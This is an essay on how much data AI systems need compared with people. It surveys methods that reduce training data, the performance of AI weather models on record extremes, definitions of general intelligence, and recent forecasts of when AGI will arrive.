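Mandal and colleagues replace Solomonoff's criterion, the length of a program, with success on unseen text. Their method doesn't require any of the networks to contain a short rule.

The returns from extra passes through the text fall quickly. With 256 passes, an ordinary ensemble cut the data needed by a factor of about 10, and the new method by about 12. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the new method's factor only to 12.9. In 960 passes, the networks process 96 billion tokens to replace about 1.3 billion tokens of fresh text. The best version with 256 passes also has to run 128 saved copies for every prediction, although 16 do nearly as well.

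### Text written by models

A developer short of text can also have a language model write more. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. A small network trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as many originals. Joining all the versions of each document into one long text raised that figure to 1.64. The best method divided each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how one piece led to the next, which raised it to 1.80.

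This saves data only if one leaves out the data used to train the model that wrote the new text. That model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the originals contained. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a model trained only on the originals, given enough compute, but training a capable one was too expensive for them to try.

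Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided most of this problem by training the model that generates new text on the same data as the final model. They paired documents on related subjects, trained the generating model to write one of each pair from the other, and used it to produce new documents. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. Yang and colleagues argue that this model has to infer the idea two documents share, which ordinary pretraining does not require.

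The smaller experiment limited the model to 10 billion unique tokens of real text and 200 billion tokens of training. Its average accuracy on a set of question-answering tests was 47.7% when it trained only on repeated real text and 50.0% when it also trained on synthetic text. With 20 times as much real text, accuracy was 53.2%, so adding synthetic text gave about 42% of the improvement that the extra real text did. About 15% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones, though the rate fell to 9% when the model that wrote them had more text to learn from.

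Yang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of final training, but that amount excludes the compute needed to find the pairs, train the writer and generate 75 billion tokens. Knoche also points out that the team found the pairs with a model from outside the experiment, so the method was not completely self-contained.

### Practice at inferring rules

One experiment comes close to testing the central claim that learning to infer rules helps a machine learn other things. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on moving patterns before showing them any text. Each pattern appears on a 12-by-12 grid whose cells each have one of ten values. At every step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence of grids has its own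 network, so a model can predict the next grid well only if it infers the hidden rule from the earlier grids.

After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They reached the usual level of performance 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than models that had not seen the patterns. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 4% to 6% lower. Training first on the patterns even helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

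Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that the models' starting values could explain much of this gain. When they repeated one of the experiments, practice on the patterns improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then made the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training much smaller. This alone improved the model that had never seen the patterns by 9.0%, and practice on the patterns no longer made a noticeable difference. They didn't look for the best amount of practice under the new settings, and their largest model had 881 million parameters, while Lee and colleagues went up to 3 billion. The original gains may therefore hold in some larger models, but researchers would have to test them against models with better starting values.

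Stern and colleagues also compared models trained with equal compute. Models trained partly on patterns never predicted ordinary text better than models trained only on text, even when just 100 million tokens of text were available and the text-only models had to repeat them. Models trained on patterns first also lost their ability to predict them after moving on to text. Mixing patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' language.

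The practice did help when it was added to the usual training and text was scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models that had first trained on patterns, or on long strings of nested brackets, predicted text better than those that had not. By a billion tokens the advantage was gone. The smaller amounts are close to what a child might hear, which is why BabyLM, a competition for training language models on little text, sets its limit at 100 million words. But the benefit was small even at 50 million tokens, where practice on brackets raised the average score on 22 tests from 0.024 to 0.032. Practice at inferring artificial rules therefore gives at most a weak advantage in learning language, and only when text is scarce.

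### Practice inside a world model

Model-based reinforcement learning has reduced the data needed by much more, although in narrower settings. DQN, an early program that learned Atari games from the screen, trained on 200 million frames per game. EfficientZero, the program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), used a five-hundredth of that, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, its median across 26 games was 1.16, compared with 0.96 for DQN, but it beat the human score in only 14 of them. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a successor that reached a median of 1.29 with the same two hours.

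Before each move, the newer program samples several possible actions, simulates what would follow, and uses most of its remaining simulated moves on the actions that look best. It also revisits old experience and uses its improved world model to recalculate what it should have done, so it can learn from a single real move many times. According to Knoche, it still does badly in some games where rewards are rare and take a long series of moves to reach, because it lacks a person's ideas about what might be worth trying.

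Minecraft is a harder test because each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and obtaining a diamond takes thousands of decisions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which trained without playing the game. It learned a simulation of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, practised inside that simulation, and obtained diamonds in the real game. An earlier OpenAI program had learned from 100 times as much data and did substantially worse.

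The recordings lasted 2,500 hours, 7,500 times as long as the experienced player's 20 minutes, though that player had also spent many hours learning. Dreamer 4 needed the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of the recordings to learn most of what actions do. This could matter outside games, because there is far more video of people doing things than there are records of their exact movements. The researchers still needed a lot of hardware, training models with 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips.

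These results are good evidence for the looser version of step 3, in which a learner needs a world model but not a compact law. They are weaker evidence that the same method would help language models. A reader of Knoche's essay noted that a model learning to write software can run its program, which often takes less compute and is more accurate than imagining the result. Imagined practice should help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, as with robots and laboratory experiments.

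### Building in a symmetry

People can also reduce the data a network needs by building a known fact into its design. When a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it and otherwise stay the same. An ordinary network that predicts these forces from the atoms' coordinates has to learn this from examples. Suppose it needs 36 examples of a flat molecule, one for every 10 degrees of a full turn. If the designers arrange the network's calculations so that turning the input always turns the output by the same angle, one example is enough. In learning theory terms, the designers have removed every candidate rule that treats one direction differently from another.

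Compute can replace much of this design work. A program can make the 36 turned copies, turn the forces to match, and train an ordinary network on all of them. This requires no new measurements, but the network has 36 times as many examples to process and learns the symmetry only approximately. A built-in symmetry should therefore help most when researchers have few measurements and little compute.

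Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to such help in general in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that general methods overtake it as computing power grows. The benefit of practice on patterns and brackets similarly disappeared with more text.

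By contrast, Wu and Tegmark's law-finding program extended its lead over an ordinary network as the amount of data grew. The program assumed that each region of its world had a short law, which was exactly true in those simulations. The symmetry of an isolated molecule is also exact, so more data will not contradict it. An assumption that is only approximately right, such as a law of falling that omits air resistance, will eventually limit a learner. Sutton's objection therefore applies most strongly to approximate human knowledge. It hardly applies to ensembles or imagined practice, which contain little human knowledge and improve with more compute.

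### What the savings cost

The savings below have different starting points, so they cannot be ranked or multiplied together.

| Method | Reported saving in data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | Nearly 4 times | As much training compute as four times the text would take |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 5.17 times, as an estimated limit | Ever larger and more numerous networks |
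| Saved copies over 960 passes | 12.9 times | 96 billion tokens processed to replace 1.3 billion |
| 32 rewrites or explanations per document | 1.48 to 1.80 times | 2 to 4 billion generated tokens, and a writer trained on 15 trillion |
| Writer trained on the same text | 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much text | Finding pairs, training the writer and generating 75 billion tokens |
| Practice on cellular automata | 1.3 to 1.6 times faster learning, but no clear gain with better starting weights | 164 million extra training tokens |
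| EfficientZero | 500 times, compared with DQN | Imagined moves and repeated study of old experience |
| Dreamer 4 | 100 times, compared with OpenAI's earlier program | A large world model and hundreds of chips |

Knoche expects this pattern to continue. He thinks some methods can still save both data and compute, but that as researchers use these up, each further saving in data will require more compute. Stern and colleagues have since cast doubt on his main example, the practice on cellular automata. Their own result is a better example, because the smaller starting numbers improved the model without extra data or compute. Stronger weight decay also needs almost no extra compute once someone has found the right setting, and neither method involves inferring rules.

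### Steady gains or a missing discovery?

Patel's claim is compatible with these results because he is describing the largest models, whose developers could usually buy or collect more data. Most of the savings for language come from small experiments with 100 or 200 million tokens, where researchers deliberately ruled out adding more. Progress in these experiments has been quick. Kim and colleagues estimated a limit of about 5 times in September 2025, and by June 2026 Mandal and colleagues had reached 12.9 times, though against a different baseline. Both relied mainly on repeated passes, strong regularisation and ensembles, so the progress came from refinements rather than a new principle.

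Companies are approaching the problem in different ways. Q Labs argues that data will eventually limit AI because compute grows much faster than data does. It has published its methods and results, so far with models of 1.8 billion parameters. Apple researchers helped develop the method that trains a writer on the same text, and tested it in training runs of up to a trillion tokens. Researchers at Cohere, which develops language models, helped with the work that cast doubt on practice with cellular automata. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is betting more openly on a discovery, but has not shown any results.

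These refinements still leave a large gap between models and people. If the 12.9-fold saving held with twice as much text, a person's 200 million words would be equivalent to about 2.6 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would still have used nearly 4,000 times as much. Kim and colleagues found that combining rewriting and ensembles gives a larger benefit than either alone. Even if the largest savings from each multiplied in full, a gap of more than 2,000-fold would remain. In Atari games, a few improvements to learning and planning cut the data needed 500-fold, so a large saving can come from several improvements rather than one discovery. Nobody has yet shown a comparable series of improvements for language.

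## Does general intelligence require learning from little data?

Even with the largest reductions in training data so far, a leading language model would still need thousands of times as much text as a person. This hardly matters if developers can afford the data and can collect it for every kind of work they want AI to do. Step 4 of the argument, that weak generalisation is what holds back general intelligence, would then be false if general intelligence is defined by performance.

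### Spreading the cost of training

Patel explains in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that AI companies can afford wasteful training because they train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. He contrasts this with a programmer who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before she was any good. Nobody would pay to train her, because she could only work on one project at a time. If a skill costs $50 million to teach a model and is used a billion times, each use costs 5 cents. If the skill is needed only 5,000 times, each use costs $10,000.

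The companies are betting that the usual tasks of software engineers, analysts and accountants are common enough to train for in advance. Patel takes the companies' fast-growing revenue as evidence that such training is already very valuable.

DeepMind's AlphaStar became an expert at the strategy game StarCraft II without learning efficiently. It learned from 971,000 recorded human games, which is 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. The essay rightly presents this as a failure of data efficiency, but AlphaStar could make up for it because computers can easily play millions of games.

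Few jobs have a simulator like that. Patel himself doubts that developers can cover everything in advance. He thinks people in some jobs, including software engineering, face problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data.

### Work that lacks data

Robotics is a clear example. Patel notes that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. If a person can do such tasks through the robot, its body is not the obstacle. But the person also has a lifetime of experience using her own hands, which the AI lacks.

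Rare situations are hard to cover because there are so many kinds. Suppose drivers face 10,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Waymo's 200 million miles would then contain about two examples of each. But an ordinary car would meet one of these hazards every 10,000 miles on average, or roughly once a year. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* adds that people are extremely reliable at many tasks, so a machine that succeeds 90% of the time is often of little use. It also states that further gains in accuracy take exponentially more data.

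Other knowledge exists in only one workplace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. That is far longer than any career, but only 1/200 of AlphaStar's practice. If only one person does a job, four months of recording would yield only four months of experience, and the AI would have to learn the skills specific to that job from that person, as an apprentice does.

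Firms may also refuse to share what they know, since it often protects them from competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm and promise not to use the data elsewhere. But each model would then learn from one firm's data instead of the whole industry's, so it would need to learn more from each example.

In research, the data may not exist at all. Today's models learned how transformers work from the 2017 paper and from millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that people wrote afterwards. If an AI system invented an equally important technique, that follow-up material would not exist. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". An AI company could compensate by having models write their own explanations and practice problems, but this would take time and computing power, and such material is often less effective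 than what people write.

Neither Patel nor Forethought estimates how much human work falls into each of these groups. Counting whole jobs would be misleading, because most jobs contain both common and unusual tasks. An accountant might spend 90% of her time on standard work and 10% on problems peculiar to her firm. AI trained only on standard work could do that 90%, but the firm would still need an accountant for the rest. A count of the jobs AI could replace would therefore leave out all the work it could do in hers.

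### Knowing a law and using it

Even if many tasks lack data, a language model doesn't need to infer the known laws of physics from a few observations, because the textbooks in its training text already state them. The test by Vafa and colleagues suggested that a model can have learned Newton's law of gravitation and still fail to identify it as the law that applies.

After learning a physical law, a person or machine still has to notice when it applies, find the quantities it refers to, and work out the consequences in time to act. A robot that knows Newton's laws of motion may still drop a tray of full glasses if it can't judge how heavy each glass is and how easily it slides, then correct its balance within a fraction of a second.

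Even the person who discovers a law may not see most of its consequences. Forethought observes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. A program that discovered a correct equation would still have to learn how to use it.

Inferring rules should help more where nobody has written them down. Suppose a manager approves every expense claim under $500 except those for travel, which go to her deputy. A new employee might work this out from a handful of claims. This is a system law, like the rules of a game, but unlike the laws of physics, it isn't in any textbook. An AI that can infer such rules from little data may therefore be more useful in workplaces than in physics.

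### Fields that may have no short laws

The best argument that some fields have no short laws is that they are full of historical accidents. A learner can't work out from any principle that the French for "dog" is "chien". Someone who wants to know 20,000 unrelated words has to come across each one at least once, however clever she is. Much of biology is similar, because evolution kept whatever happened to work. The full description of such a field is long, and no learner can obtain it from a few observations.

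The best reply is that short principles can still explain a great deal. A child who has learned how English forms plurals can give the plural of a newly invented word. The genetic code translates 64 three-letter combinations into 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and almost all living things share it. People also predict one another's actions by assuming that others act on what they want and believe. Someone who sees a man patting his pockets at his front door can guess at a glance that he is looking for his keys.

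These principles reduce the data a learner needs, but they don't determine most of the details. A learner can use the genetic code to work out the order of amino acids in a protein, but not to work out which drug will block that protein. The guess about the keys also relies on knowing about doors, locks and pockets. A learner that was good at finding laws would still need many facts, and language models trained on trillions of words already store more of these than any person does.

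### When the law is the slower tool

Sometimes the laws are known, but applying them takes a lot of computation. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins learn from known structures instead of calculating the forces on every atom. Weather forecasting gives a more detailed test, because forecasts from learned models can be compared every day with forecasts from programs that solve the physical equations.

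The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading physics-based model, which uses supercomputers to solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. AI models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, mostly from 1979 onward. They are often more accurate on average than the physics-based model, and they can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*).

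The AI models still depend on the equations through their data, even though nobody wrote the equations into the networks. In ERA5, a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, and most AI forecasts start from a description of the current weather that such a model helped to produce.

Unprecedented weather should reveal the limits of this approach, because a network has only past data to learn from, while the equations in a physics-based model stay the same when a record is broken. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast for 2020. They counted a record whenever one square on the map passed its previous extreme for that month, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models mostly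 did better over all days, but the physics-based model did better on records at nearly all forecast lengths.

The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

Another explanation is that these AI models give a single forecast and are trained to keep its squared error small, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and temperatures of 36°C and 42°C are equally likely. The best forecast by this measure is 39°C, which is 3 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42°C. Someone who looked only at record days would see a ceiling in the forecasts, even if the forecaster had judged the chance of a record correctly.

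Looking only at record days also hides false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by separately examining cases where the forecast itself passed the record, and the physics-based model still did better. In a later comparison, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking depended on the measure. The physics-based model tended to win when they counted only extreme events, but AI models generally won on measures that also counted false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing extremes, and the physics-based model by predicting too many.

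### Forecasts with probabilities

A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show how likely each outcome is. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for record heat on land in 2022. They tested the physics-based ensemble with and without a standard statistical correction. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record is broken and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better.

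| Forecast | Reduction in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | (baseline) | 39% to 45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9% to 16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11% to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9% to 17% |

The AI ensembles gave the best probabilities. But a simple correction stopped the physics-based ensemble from missing so many records entirely, so most of those misses came from errors that could be identified from past forecasts.

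Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year and included events that exceeded the records by more. The AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, two days ahead. They scored 55% to 62% better for heat that exceeded the record by twice the usual year-to-year variation.

The AI ensembles gained mostly by avoiding false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted heat that far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. When such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones, though there were only 28 cases and some may have belonged to the same heatwave.

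The results for wind were mixed, and a small version of the AI model GenCast did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record when forecasting two days ahead. Rankings also depended on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers compared the forecasts with. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their lead at the old heat record, though most regained it at temperatures further above the record.

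### Learning from storms elsewhere

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

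In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) investigated why two AI models succeeded. They found many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. Their tests suggest that the models applied what they had learned from those storms to Dubai, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain the models without the stronger storms, which would have been a more direct test.

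Some of the same researchers had done such a test with tropical cyclones, and found that an AI model could apply what it learned in one ocean to another, but could not apply what it learned from weaker storms to stronger ones. When they removed all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data, the model could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed those storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 cyclones in that basin.

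More specialised data can also help with cyclones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare, sudden turns. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer system whose developers added a database of past cyclones to its training and have run it live since June 2025. They report that its track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later, and that it predicts a cyclone's strength better than specialised regional models. These results don't show whether it handles sudden turns any better.

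Weather models can therefore do without explicit laws over a wide range of conditions, including many that set local records. They seem to fail when nothing similar has happened anywhere in their data, which is where knowing the law should help most, according to step 3. They also learn from decades of detailed data on the whole planet, while a model starting work in an unfamiliar office has nothing comparable.

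### Learning quickly and remembering

Language models can learn quickly in context, but what they learn that way does not last. What they learn through training does last, but it takes far more attempts. The first problem is like that of a man with severe amnesia, who might learn a card game in ten minutes and have to learn it again the next day. The second is like that of a slow student, who might take a month to learn the same game and then play it for life.

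Critics of present systems point to different problems. In an earlier essay, which *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* discusses, Patel argued that continual learning is necessary, unsolved and a huge bottleneck to replacing white-collar workers. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while people use it, so this criticism is largely about remembering. His June 2026 essay is about how much data systems need, and so about how quickly they learn. Chollet's formula likewise measures only how efficiently a system acquires skills, so a system that forgot them a week later would score no lower.

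*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats data efficiency, continual learning and generalisation as three separate problems and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The results from unfamiliar games contradict the claim about data efficiency, at least if one counts only task data. They provide much less evidence about learning that lasts for months.

In many workplaces an AI system would need to learn quickly and remember what it learned. A firm might see an unusual kind of contract ten times a year, far too few for a training method that needs hundreds of attempts. A model that learned the contract quickly but forgot it would have to ask the same questions every time. Written notes can help, as they did with the catapult puzzles, but some skills are hard to put into words. Forethought expects future models to store something closer to thoughts than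 to text, which might preserve more of what they learn. So far nobody has shown that this kind of memory works over months on a job.

Finding laws would help with only part of this. A short rule is easy to store, but the system still has to retain it, recall it at the right moment and revise it when the firm changes its policy.

### What each definition requires

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so under his definition general intelligence requires learning from little data. *AI Learning Efficiency* similarly argues that language models are not close to general intelligence because a general intelligence would learn more efficiently. The argument is sound if one accepts Chollet's definition, but it gives no reason to prefer that definition to one based on performance. Even for Chollet, learning efficiently in one area is not enough. EMPA, for example, learned small video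 games about as quickly as people, but its vocabulary of rules covered little else.

Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence using cognitive tests. Under their definition, learning from little data helps but is not strictly necessary, because developers can collect data for known kinds of test. The exception is a test that requires the AI to learn something new on the spot. Learning from little data is also not sufficient, because an efficient learner that had not yet studied would fail the tests of knowledge.

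OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence by performance on most economically valuable work, so a system could qualify without doing some of the hardest tasks. If common tasks make up well over half the value of human work, training on large amounts of data could be enough. If work that involves robotics, rare situations, firm-specific knowledge or research makes up more than half, learning from little data is necessary in practice. The system would also need to be reliable and retain what it learns.

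A definition of general intelligence that covers the full range of human cognitive work is harder to meet with data alone, because that work includes research on questions nobody has studied and jobs that only one person does. To meet it, a model seems to need the ability to learn a task from little data about that task. The model could still read trillions of words first, as long as that reading prepared it to learn each new job from a few examples.

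## How much would such a learner change the forecasts?

A learner that needed little data would bring general intelligence sooner only if somebody found it in time. The possibility of finding one should therefore usually change today's forecast much less than an actual discovery would. Similarly, a taxi might get a woman home 40 minutes earlier than the bus she is waiting for, but if taxis hardly ever use that road, she should expect to save only a minute or two.

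### A model with two routes

Suppose general intelligence can arrive in either of two ways. Developers might get there by improving present methods, or researchers might discover the new learner and then spend some years turning it into a general system. The faster route sets the date:

arrival = the earlier of P and F + B

P is the number of years the present route takes, F is the number of years until somebody finds the learner, and B is the number of years needed to build a general system from it. If discovery has a constant rate of r per year, the expected saving is

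(P − B) − (1 − e^(−r(P − B))) ÷ r

when P is greater than B, and zero otherwise. The table assumes a rate of 5% a year and three years of development. These numbers are illustrations, because nobody knows either figure.

| Present route takes | Saving if somebody finds the learner today | Chance of finding it in time to matter | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2 years | 10% | 0.1 years |
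| 12 years | 9 years | 36% | 1.75 years |
| 30 years | 27 years | 74% | 12 years |

If the present approach never produces general intelligence, reaching it depends entirely on discovering such a learner. The average wait is then 23 years, with an even chance of general intelligence within about 17.

Development might take less than three years. One reader of Samuel Knoche's June 2026 essay on LessWrong noted that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became central to training every leading model within one year, 2025. The reader thought a prototype of a better learner could spread just as fast. If development takes one year, the expected saving rises to 2.5 years if the present route takes 12 years, and to 0.4 years if it takes 5.

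A forecaster who is unsure about present methods should care more about the learner. Suppose she gives present methods an 80% chance of succeeding in exactly five years and a 20% chance of never succeeding. If she then accounts for the possible discovery of the learner, her median, the date by which she thinks general intelligence is as likely as not to have arrived, stays at five years. But her chance of general intelligence within 25 years rises from 80% to 93%. The learner helps mainly if present methods fail, and the median doesn't reflect that benefit.

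### How forecasters have treated data

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was for years the best-known attempt to forecast when very powerful AI would arrive, and data were central to it. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation.

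Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from how much a person's brain computes while growing up. At 10^15 calculations a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10^24. This is roughly how much computation training would take if developers had a learner as efficient as a person. Cotra gave the anchor little weight because machine learning was much less efficient than a person. Developers reached such totals long ago. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training Meta's small Llama 3.1 model took about 7 × 10^23 calculations. If Cotra's estimate for the brain is about right, a lack of computing power is not what has kept developers from building such a learner.

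For her other main anchors, Cotra assumed that developers would train a very large neural network by roughly the methods of 2020. The computation required then depends on the task horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has improved it. The horizon is about a second of reading for predicting the next word, and about a million seconds for running a project whose success becomes clear only after 12 days. With the same number of examples, training for the project would take about a million times as much computation. Cotra considered horizons from about a second to many years and arrived at a median forecast of around 2050.

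Models trained largely by predicting single tokens have since learned to complete tasks that take people hours. That suggests skill at short steps carries over to long tasks better than the longest horizons implied. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

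Newer forecasts mostly extrapolate what AI can do, without estimating how much data it will need. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an updated model with three ways to estimate when AI will become an "Automated Coder". At that point, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One method extrapolates the length of programming task that AI can complete. Another extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities.

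The group's favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, put uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

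This calculation doesn't measure data efficiency. The full model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so a breakthrough in data efficiency would appear only as faster growth in the trends. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen his forecast a bit, particularly if AI-generated text and practice problems turned out to be unreliable.

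### Current dates

Three months later the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

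The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). He had said in April that continual learning and memory were still unsolved, so he evidently expects these problems to be solved soon or thinks they will not delay AGI for long.

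Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed two relevant questions in July 2026. Its "weakly general AI" must pass language tests and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, an explicit limit on task data. Its "first general AI system" must pass a harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Panellists then estimated when it would arrive, assuming it did so before then.

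| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
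| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The forecasts differ partly because the rows describe different achievements and partly because the institute surveyed its panel before much of the year's progress. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

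If AI Futures is right, even a learner discovered tomorrow could hardly bring general intelligence sooner than the present route. If the experts' forecast of 2050 is right, the illustrative 5% rate and three years of development would bring it about eight years sooner on average. But subtracting eight years from 2050 would be a mistake, because many of those experts have presumably already allowed for new discoveries.

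These forecasts also move by far more than the learner would probably move the short ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Neither change followed the announcement of a learner that needed much less data.

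### The same gap, different conclusions

People who agree that machines learn much less efficiently than humans disagree widely about what this implies. Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, expects a compact new algorithm and guesses that AGI will need "one consumer gaming GPU", even to train it from scratch. Millions of people own such a GPU, so the world would not have to build data centres before using the discovery, and machines could surpass people very soon after the first such learner appears.

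Byrnes says he bases this guess less on sample efficiency than on how much computation he thinks the brain does. Cotra's lifetime figure of 10^24 calculations would take a processor doing 10^14 a second about 300 years, so his guess can be right only if the brain does much less computation than that or an algorithm can be more efficient than the brain.

Knoche draws the opposite conclusion about hardware. Because he thinks further savings in data will mostly require more computation, he expects training an AGI to take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer processor could supply. The finished model might still run on such a processor. He also argues that even if AI stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, it could still automate many jobs quickly, because each additional copy of a trained model needs only enough computing to run it.

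Knoche's case weakens one argument for a sudden leap, but it does not rule out a more efficient method. He surveyed known methods, while Byrnes is talking about one that researchers haven't found. But Byrnes has not published an algorithm that anyone could test.

In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard sees the gap as a reason to expect a long wait. Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and thinks it impossible to say whether it is 30 or 120 years away. Bouchard argues that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it is no basis for a prediction.

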